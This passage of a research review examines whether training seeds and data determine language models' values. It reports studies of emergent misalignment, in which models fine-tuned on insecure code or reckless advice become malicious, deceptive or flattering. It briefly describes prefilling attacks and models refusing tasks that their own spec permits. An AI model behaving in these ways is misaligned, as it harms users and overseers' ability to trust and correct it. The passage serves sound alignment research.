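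Testing whether the seed mattered requires comparing the two seeds with each other. A p-value of 0.051 means that Llama-3.1-70B's smaller drop, 0.99, was about 1.95 standard errors from zero, so its standard error was about 0.51. If the larger drop is about as uncertain, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.51 = 0.72. The difference is 1.07, or 1.5 standard errors. The same calculation gives 0.7 standard errors for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and fewer than two for Qwen3-30B-Base. None of these splits is good evidence that the seed had an effect.

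The clearest sign of a seed effect is in a model that Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected. Insecure code made Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct slightly worse than secure code with one seed and slightly better with the other, and the two results are about 2.8 standard errors apart. With eleven models to compare, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about one time in twenty. It is also small, at 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, and it could come from the copies trained on secure code. (These figures are rough, since they treat all the completions as independent.)

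### Skill at the task and loss on the data

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive points in training. In seven runs the finished model was significantly misaligned. In those runs, the last checkpoint that was not significantly misaligned already had, on average, 93 percent of the final skill at writing insecure code. The figure was above 90 percent in five of the seven, so stopping early would have kept nearly all the skill. OpenAI did not provide checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned it with a learning rate of 3 percent of the default, which makes each adjustment to the weights much smaller. This kept 97.7 percent of the skill and removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

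The seed affected when the last acceptable checkpoint occurred. In Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 of about 40 with one seed, when the model had 97 percent of the skill, and at step 12 with the other, when the model had 75 percent.

A checkpoint that shows no significant misalignment on ordinary questions may still have some. When system prompts (standing instructions) told the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B to be evil or malicious or to write insecure code, 43 to 48 percent of its completions were misaligned. The rate was 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model and only 21 to 27 percent for the copy trained on secure code. Training on insecure code had therefore already changed the early checkpoint in a way that ordinary questions did not reveal. In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the early checkpoint behaved much more like the copy trained on secure code.

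Zhang and colleagues looked for another way to avoid misalignment and found none. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning schedules, which set how strongly training adjusts the weights at each point. Some reduce the adjustments smoothly, while others repeatedly enlarge them again, which might move a model from one valley of the loss landscape to another. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the better-aligned run had equal or lower training loss.

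On a set of 24 questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On the two largest sets, with 200 and 320 questions, it was between 1.5 and about 4 points. Most of the apparent advantage on the small set was therefore noise, and even the smaller figures are probably too high because they are the best result from many comparisons. Runs with lower loss, meaning they had fitted the risky advice better, mostly behaved worse elsewhere.

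The two experiments can both be right, although one seems to show that a model can learn the task without the misalignment and the other that it can't. The first measures skill, by checking whether the model's programs have a security hole. The second measures loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each successive token of the training answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checkpoint leaves a hole in 93 programs out of 100 and typically gives the right token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. At the end of training, the model leaves a hole in every program and the typical probability is 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The checkpoint has 93 percent of the final skill but a clearly higher loss. Even if it is much better aligned, it isn't a counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' result, because they compared runs at equal or lower loss.

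The training data differ too, and financial advice is closer to medical advice than to code. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their experiment with reckless medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned. In eleven of them, the last acceptable checkpoint came within the first four steps, after an average of 39 percent of the total drop in loss. The twelfth had no acceptable checkpoint. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result well. Bad medical advice is closer than flawed code to the harmful behaviour that the test measures, so it is harder to learn the advice without the behaviour. Model size may also contribute. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues' model has 32 billion.

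If the loss largely determines how misaligned a model becomes, as Zhang and colleagues' result suggests, reruns that reach the same loss should behave about equally badly. As a possible reason, Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. The seed would then matter little, as in CoinRun. But Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule, not the seed, and used only one model and one dataset in this test. They also note that their runs may all have ended in the same valley, or in separate valleys that all lead to misalignment.

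### The same fine-tuning on different checkpoints

All these fine-tuning experiments used one set of pretrained weights per model. Among the 278 small models trained on a map of cities, differences from pretraining mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, so the experiments may miss the largest source of variation. In a related study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared generalization across pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions.

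During pretraining, the loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable, but performance on tests with a tempting shortcut fluctuated sharply. One test lists solved sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81 percent of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion.

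The researchers then fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction changed repeatedly across pretraining. The effect stayed close to zero, so its direction could have changed by chance, and this is weaker evidence than the jumps in arithmetic.

A second comparison gave a larger difference. Wen and colleagues took the checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens and trained both further on the same 50,000 examples, 1,000 of them safety examples. They then tested both with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53 percent for resistance and the later one 21 percent. The researchers had chosen this pair because one did well and the other badly on their shortcut tests, so two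 checkpoints picked at random would probably differ less. A developer looking only at the pretraining loss would have had no reason to expect the gap.

These checkpoints come from a single run, so they do not show what a new seed would do, but the probable cause of the jumps is relevant to seeds. One more training step barely changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines whether the model relies on shortcuts. When they continued pretraining on text selected to encourage or discourage shortcuts, the model's performance on the arithmetic test settled accordingly. Two reruns with different seeds would finish pretraining on different text, so they might differ in the same way. Nobody has tested this on models of that size.

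### Whether the scores measure a value

A difference in misalignment scores is evidence of different values only if the scores measure values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a case where something much more superficial affected the scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The rate of misaligned answers fell sharply after only 40 safe examples and stayed low even when the risky advice returned. The model seemed to have recovered its good values almost at once, and further training on risky advice no longer seemed to change them.

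But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues cut them to a similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Perhaps a few dozen long answers were enough to change the model's style, and the test could not distinguish a new style from new aims. The test consisted of eight questions, and another language model judged the answers. The experiment used one model and concerned recovery from misalignment, so length may not explain differences between seeds. But the result shows that rerun experiments should control for length and style before attributing a difference to values.

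A single score can also hide differences that are there. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Since some behaviours were already common before fine-tuning, they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

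Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 60 to 80 percent, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to 100 percent.

They compared these profiles with the rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies rely on. That rate predicted the overall amount of change well but predicted poorly which behaviours had changed. Among the 104 fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had exactly the same rate. In 68 percent of those pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median pair's largest difference was 0.28, while retesting one model on different samples of questions typically gives about 0.07. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

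The models in these pairs differed in their starting model or their training data, never in the seed alone, so the result doesn't show that reruns have different profiles. It does show how an experimenter could miss such a difference by comparing only overall rates. One rerun might become deceptive and another discriminatory, even though their overall rates are the same.

Capability is another possible confound. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest shift, also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its worse answers may have been mistakes. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Both findings may be right, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models with more than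 200 billion weights, and the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion.

### The missing experiment

In none of the studies discussed here was a language model fine-tuned with enough different seeds to show how much its values vary with the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds, Domingues and colleagues used one, and Li and colleagues averaged their cheese experiment over four. If a fifth of all reruns produced a misaligned model, two seeds would produce no misaligned model 64 percent of the time.

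The literature lacks a version of McCoy and colleagues' hundred reruns that tests a value instead of a rule of syntax. Baines and colleagues' clerk, who assigns crews to voyages, would be a good subject because the charter and the price always favour the same crew in the ambiguous examples. An experimenter would leave out the documents that favour one motive and fine-tune one model on these examples a hundred separate times, changing only the seed between runs. The runs should reach the same accuracy and nearly the same held-out loss, because Zhang and colleagues found that alignment follows the loss.

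The experimenter would then give every run the same 500 assignments in which the charter and the price conflict, and record each run's choices separately. Even if every run had the same 50 percent chance of following the charter, the rates at which they followed it would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, so only a larger spread would show that the seed matters.

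A large spread would not be enough to show different values, because a run might have learned a habit that applies only to crews. The experimenter would therefore also test decisions on other subjects, such as whether a hospital should treat patients in the order its rules require or in the order that costs least. If the runs that choose cheap crews also tend to put cost first in the hospital, they have something like a value, but if the choices are unrelated, they have only separate habits. Each answer should be a single choice from fixed options, so that length and style can't affect the score, and a test of general capability would identify runs that are merely confused.

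This part of the experiment is computationally feasible. Running a hundred seeds for one combination of model and data would take about as many runs as Domingues and colleagues made for their 104 combinations. They explain that running several seeds for each combination would have required much more computing. Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning took only about 40 steps per run.

Repeating the pretraining is harder, and without it the experiment could not separate two of the competing views. If all hundred runs followed the charter, training might favour that motive in general, or this one set of pretrained weights might. With several pretraining runs, each fine-tuned many times, the experimenter could divide a run's score into parts:

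score = overall average + effect of pretraining run + effect of fine-tuning seed + sampling error

If pretraining determines a model's values, the second term should be large and the third small. If goals are underspecified in the way that syntax was for BERT, the third term should be large too. If training reliably favours one motive, both should be small. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their fifteen pretrained T5 models, and Pythia offers ten reruns at several sizes, so a small version of this experiment is possible now. However, models this small may not have values stable enough to measure.

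## Whether the learned values can be predicted

Developers who know the rules by which training shapes a model's values can choose the training data accordingly, but nobody can know the values beforehand if accidents of training determine them. Experts failed to foresee one of the best-known results in this field, that training on insecure code can make a language model malicious. Before publishing it, Evans and his colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told Qureshi (2026), on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

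Evans calls it "a little survey", and it shows only that researchers in early 2025 did not know a rule for predicting the learned values. There may still be one. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites the survey as evidence of critical gaps in the understanding of alignment. Yet its own experiments produce the effect with new sets of harmful examples, in three families of models, at sizes down to half a billion parameters, and with several training methods. Because the effect recurs so reliably, it is probably not an accident.

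### Forecasts from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for a predictive rule in the model's state before fine-tuning. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the prompts from a harmful dataset into a single point. Then they gave it 822 questions from real chatbot conversations that a model could answer harmfully, and measured how far its activity on each question was from that point. After fine-tuning the model on the harmful data, they had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the model's answers were.

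The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were rated was −0.73. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put things in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.) Before the models were fine-tuned, it was only −0.07. The correlation for individual questions is probably weaker than −0.73, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result for the layer of the network where the correlation was strongest.

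The format of the training examples also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same bad medical advice as short computer programs, training on it caused much less misalignment. Across all the datasets they converted, the misalignment rate was about half as high in the code format as in the advice format. The test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they resemble the advice examples more than the code.

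In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a dataset would cause a given problem. They compiled over 5,000 cases, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception. A forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability to a case in which the behaviour increased than to one in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.45.

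The researchers' own system scored 0.80 on datasets and stronger models that they had not used to develop it. In this system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes towards the behaviour being predicted and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour in general. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the behaviour is after other fine-tuning runs and how often the model already shows it. The formula relies almost entirely on the breadth rating. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it scored 0.785. The data had contained useful evidence that the forecasters had not known to look for.

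These forecasts are still rough. The behaviour increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so a forecaster that always predicted a 22 percent chance of an increase would have a mean squared error of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. Chen and colleagues' system had an error of 0.134, about a fifth lower. They measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions and used only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time.

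### Agents with consistent preferences

Fine-tuning on harmful examples is unusual because the feedback is bad. Brown and Young asked whether one can predict what an agent will pursue when the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal and others on two goals in sequence. Each goal was one of twelve combinations of three colours and four shapes.

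For the test, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

To check whether each agent's preferences were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. They assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent chooses each one, using the same rule that reward models use for human preferences. This rule can't fit a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Scores estimated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent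 of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So each agent had something close to a ranking of all 24 objects, including those it had never seen in training.

Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. Brown and Young link the general pattern to image-processing networks' known tendency to rely on shape. But colour seemed to matter more in Langosco and colleagues' maze, so a rule about which features dominate in one maze game may not hold even in another maze game.

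Early goals also persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and it developed little preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

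### Predicting an agent from its training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the real network with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates training on those. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. S is a table of numbers that describes how readily agents learn each feature and how learning one affects the others. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v), with the same σ as in the rule for reward models. At each stage of training, the simulation adjusts w to increase

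J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it prevents the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. J is highest when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young estimate that τ is 0.698, so training ends when the goal has a value of 1.433 and the agent reaches it 81 percent of the time.

Training on one goal also changes the value of everything that resembles it. If no other object is present in training, the value of any object or feature x becomes

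new v(x) = old v(x) + (1.433 − old v(goal)) × K(x, goal) / K(goal, goal)

where K measures similarity and comes from S. In the fitted model, K is 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for crosses with themselves and −0.414 between the two. The similarity of red to a red cross is therefore 4.516 − 0.414 = 4.102, and that of crosses to a red cross is 8.882 − 0.414 = 8.468. The two add up to 12.570, which is the similarity of a red cross to itself. If all values start at zero, training on red crosses gives red a value of 1.433 × 4.102 / 12.570 = 0.47 and crosses a value of 1.433 × 8.468 / 12.570 = 0.97.

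Now suppose the agent has already trained on red diamonds. A red cross then has a value of 0.60 before the agent has been rewarded for reaching one, because it is red. The second stage only has to add 0.83, which is divided between red and crosses in the same proportions as before.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
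| Red diamonds | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

(These figures are a simplification. Brown and Young start the hidden numbers slightly below zero and simulate a hundred small steps per stage.)

The last row shows both effects. Crosses end up with little value because the agent's liking for red already earned most of the reward. The liking for diamonds survives, even though the later feedback was entirely correct, because the second stage contained no diamonds and so a preference for them never reduced the agent's reward.

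Brown and Young tested the method on training sequences they had not used to fit it. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual choices, where lower is better. "Last goal only" is a version of the method that ignores everything before the final stage. A distractor is an object in the training maze that earns no reward.

| Sequences to predict | Equal odds for every outcome | Last goal only | Full method |
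|---|---|---|---|
| A random quarter of all sequences | 0.368 | 0.207 | 0.153 |
| Two goals, after fitting on one | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.185 |
| With distractors, after fitting without | 0.366 | 0.190 | 0.154 |

Scores estimated separately from each agent's own choices still leave a divergence of 0.092, which is the lowest that scores of this kind can reach. On the random quarter, the method achieves about 78 percent of the possible improvement over equal odds, using only 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents. The order of the goals made little difference on the random quarter, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well (0.155).

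Each agent had only one seed, so the experiment does not measure the seed's effect directly, but it does limit how large that effect can be in these mazes. The method does not use an agent's seed, so it could not have predicted the choices this well if the seed had decided most of them. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, by contrast, identically trained agents split between two objects. The remaining error could come from the seed or from faults in the method, and only reruns with different seeds could separate the two.

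### Sixty-six values in four language models

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or respecting a user's choices. They fine-tuned four open base models, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, on one value at a time. They used both preference tuning on existing pairs of answers and supervised fine-tuning on conversations that a language model wrote to demonstrate the value.

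To see how training on one value affected the others, they tested the models on some 11,000 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A language model judged how well each response fitted each value. If a is the average score for a value before training and a′ is the score afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model's average score for supporting honest feedback is 0.60, and training it to resist peer pressure raises the score to 0.70. Then G = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. If the score fell to 0.45 instead, G would be −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25.

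Training on one value also changed many others. In one of the smaller models, preference tuning changed the intended value by 0.33 on average and the other values by 0.18 in either direction. In the worst case, an untargeted value fell by 0.79, so the model lost most of its support for that value.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The obvious method is to compare written descriptions of the values, assuming that training on one value will promote others with a similar meaning. They converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The similarities had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects, so they were almost useless for prediction.

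Comparing the model's internal activity predicted the effects of training much better than comparing descriptions of the values. For each value, such as honesty or tact, Liu and colleagues had the base model write responses supporting and opposing it, then took the average difference in activity between the two sets. The similarity of these differences between values had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the effects of training.

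A correlation of 0.45 is useful but far from reliable, accounting for about a fifth of the variance in the rankings. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, this method would correctly identify the larger of two randomly chosen effects about 65 percent of the time. No similarity measure of this kind could reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions while the effect of training need not be. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.89, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

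Liu and colleagues also applied this approach to models trained on several values at once. They fine-tuned a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation as if the model had written it. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the six values were similar in internal activity (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not a significant predictor.

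### Unpredicted is not the same as arbitrary

Liu and colleagues' other results count against attributing the remaining variance to chance. They compared the full tables of effects from different models. The correlations between models trained with the same method ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, even though the Olmo and Qwen models came from different organisations and pretraining runs. The correlations across the two training methods were lower, from 0.58 to 0.69. The average over all the comparisons was 0.76.

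Training affects a value in mostly regular ways, but the available theory explains only part of this regularity. A developer could currently learn more by training a small model and observing the side effects than by analysing the large model's internal activity. The training method also made more difference than the choice of model, but this may be because the two methods used different data.

This agreement is limited evidence against underspecification. Some values may shift easily under any training, which would make all the tables look alike. Each value's score is also an average over some 300 scenarios, so two models could have similar scores but make different decisions in many of those scenarios, much like Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. Results from small models do not reliably predict whether harmful data will misalign a stronger one. Chen and colleagues' system had no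 results from other models trained on the dataset in question, yet it did better than forecasters that had results from weaker models.

Liu and colleagues also compared how the models represent values internally. If one model represents two values, such as honesty and fairness, as similar, other models tend to do so too. The correlation between models' tables of similarities averaged 0.84, which the researchers regard as initial evidence of a shared space of values. But when they sorted 266 values into groups using two models whose tables had a correlation of 0.82, the agreement between the resulting groups was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

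### Whether larger models converge

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that language models' values become more orderly as the models improve. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checked whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, like the scores for objects in the mazes. They report that more capable models made choices that fitted better and had preferences that were more alike. They conclude that models form value systems of their own and that correcting outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

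Both trends have simpler explanations. A more capable model understands the questions better and contradicts itself less, so its answers could become more consistent even if it has no values of its own. Models also learn from much the same text. If each one reproduces the most common opinions in that text, and better models do so more accurately, their answers will converge. Forced choices create a further problem, because an indifferent model must still pick an option, and the wording or order of the options may then decide the answer.

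A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behavior, as they did for one of Baines and colleagues' clerks. Brown and Young avoided this problem by recording where their agents went. Their evidence of coherent preferences is therefore stronger, though it comes from a much simpler world.

The convergence, if real, would be good news only if models converge on good values. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained language models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models became more likely to flatter users, make errors and promote conspiracy theories. If training consistently produces such a side effect, a developer can discover it in a small model with little compute. But if the developer doesn't look for it, every model will have it. Having one model check another's work may not help if both have the same flaw, just as averaging the reward models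 did not help when they all favoured lists.

The map also leaves out the values that matter most for catastrophic risk. Liu and colleagues excluded the parts of the constitution about not threatening humanity's existence because the models they used tended to refuse to write examples that violated them.

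## Whether testing and further training remove the difference

A developer who can't predict which values a model will learn can still test the finished model and train it further. Held-out scores won't help if two values earn the same score, so the test has to look elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues recommend starting from a contract, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could show a model to violate. A held-out score tests only one contract, about average performance on more data of the same kind. Stress tests can cover others. Take a contract that an assistant should judge business plans on their merits:

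- A stratified test compares groups, for example whether the assistant is as candid with beginners as with experienced founders.
- A shifted test uses a new kind of input, such as grant applications.
- A contrastive test changes a detail that shouldn't matter. The assistant might receive the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and should rate both equally.

Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another, as D'Amour and colleagues found with damaged photographs. They therefore advise developers to build tests for each application rather than rely on a standard benchmark. Such tests are difficult to build for values because someone must first state what the right choice would be.

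### Conflicts that a model spec doesn't settle

A model spec is the closest thing to a contract for a language model's values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for situations in which such a document gives no clear guidance. The study drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, including versions in which the user already favored one of them. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's blog, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower price on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

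The process produced over 410,000 scenarios, of which the researchers kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each one. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The disagreement on a scenario was

D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

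The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six models score 5 on fairness and the other six score 2. At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 scenarios, and the divergence was much wider in more than 70,000.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. Three language models judged each answer, which failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives percentages for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

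| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3 | 60.7 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9 | 82.1 | 5.1 |

All five OpenAI models failed to comply with the spec in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the spec. If five models try quite different answers and none complies, perhaps no answer could. Some of the cases they read support this. For example, when a request could be dangerous but might be legitimate research, helping breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions. But hard requests could also make models both disagree and fail, so the correlation alone doesn't show that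 the spec is at fault.

The first column may matter more for underspecification. In almost a fifth of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five answers passed. In one scenario, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found all the answers equally compliant. A contract that accepts all of these answers can't be used to choose between the models, so it leaves the values behind the answers as underspecified as the training data did.

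Models can also agree with one another while all failing to comply with the spec. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the spec they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed this failure, just as comparing reruns would not have revealed that the agents all tended to run past the coin.

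The judges read the spec differently. Asked about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request, o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet thought the omission itself violated the spec's accuracy requirement. On average, two judges agreed on 72 percent of answers. Since they judged about 40 percent of answers overall to be violations, they would have agreed on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent by chance. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

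These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers set out to create conflicts. The twelve models also differ in much more than their random seeds, and Zhang and colleagues note that pretraining data and other parts of training may explain some of the disagreement. A narrower contract can be perfectly clear. Baines and colleagues' clerk, for example, either follows the charter or picks the cheapest crew. But to test the clerk, someone had to think of price as the rival motive and write assignments where price conflicts with the charter.

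### Learning several explanations and choosing one

The simplest remedy in training is to vary the situations, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few percent of levels. This works if the designers suspect that the coin's position matters. Other researchers have tried to design training procedures that reveal which features are ambiguous.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. Their method trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head must label the training pictures correctly, and the heads must make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled pictures from a new setting.

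Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. If both heads use the background, each head's answers can be predicted perfectly from the other's. If one uses the animal and the other uses the background, their answers are independent, because each head labels half the pictures "cow" and a quarter get that label from both (½ × ½ = ¼). Rewarding disagreement instead wouldn't work as well, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answers on the unlabelled pictures.

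A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets them right. One picture of a cow in a desert could be enough. Lee and colleagues tested the method by training on bird photographs that showed every waterbird against water and every landbird against land. The chosen head was right 82.4 percent of the time on the type of picture it handled worst. When they chose between two independently trained networks in the same way, the figure was 36.0 percent, because both networks had learned the background. Repeated training runs share a bias towards whichever feature is easiest to learn, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared a bias towards lists.

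Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, used a different method to make models differ from one another. They penalised pairs of models for being sensitive to the same small changes in an image, counting only changes that natural images might contain. The images in their experiment had four tiles, any one of which was enough to determine the label during training. Models trained in the ordinary way used only the tile with a handwritten digit. The table shows percentage accuracy on images where only one tile was still informative. Guessing would score 50.

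| Informative tile | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse models | Trained on the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| House number | 50.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Vehicle | 50.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

The middle column assumes that someone picks the best model for each test, which they can't do using scores on ordinary held-out data. In another experiment, on tumour images from a new hospital, fewer than 1,000 labelled images from that hospital would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

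So these methods reduce the number of correct labels a developer needs, but not to zero. They also need unlabelled examples in which the features don't occur together. If every unlabelled picture still showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, two heads that both fitted the training data would label them all the same way. For the clerk, the method would need assignments in which the charter and the price conflict, though nobody would have to notice the conflict beforehand. Neither team has tried its method on anything like a value. Their models classify images and sentences, which people can easily label correctly.

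### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find the revealing situations automatically. They define an agent's regret in a level as the best score anyone could get there minus the agent's own score. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Their alternative, minimax regret, looks for the policy π that does best against an adversary who chooses the mix Λ:

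minimise over π: the maximum over Λ of regret(π, Λ)

The mouse that always goes to the corner loses almost nothing on average if the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 percent of levels. An adversary looking for high regret would pick only those levels, where the mouse may lose as much as a full point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. An adversary looking for low scores would be less useful, because it could choose levels where the cheese is walled off and every policy scores zero.

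Real training can only approximate this. The algorithms they tested store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, and some also edit those levels to create similar ones. With the cheese usually in the corner, all of them learned the intended goal when 1 percent of levels distinguished it from the proxy, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. The best algorithm succeeded in all three grid worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy.

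That algorithm had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the best possible score for every level. Without those scores, an algorithm must use the best score the agent has achieved so far. One of the more flexible algorithms did this in the game with keys and chests, and it did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely achieved a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so their regret there looked smaller than it was.

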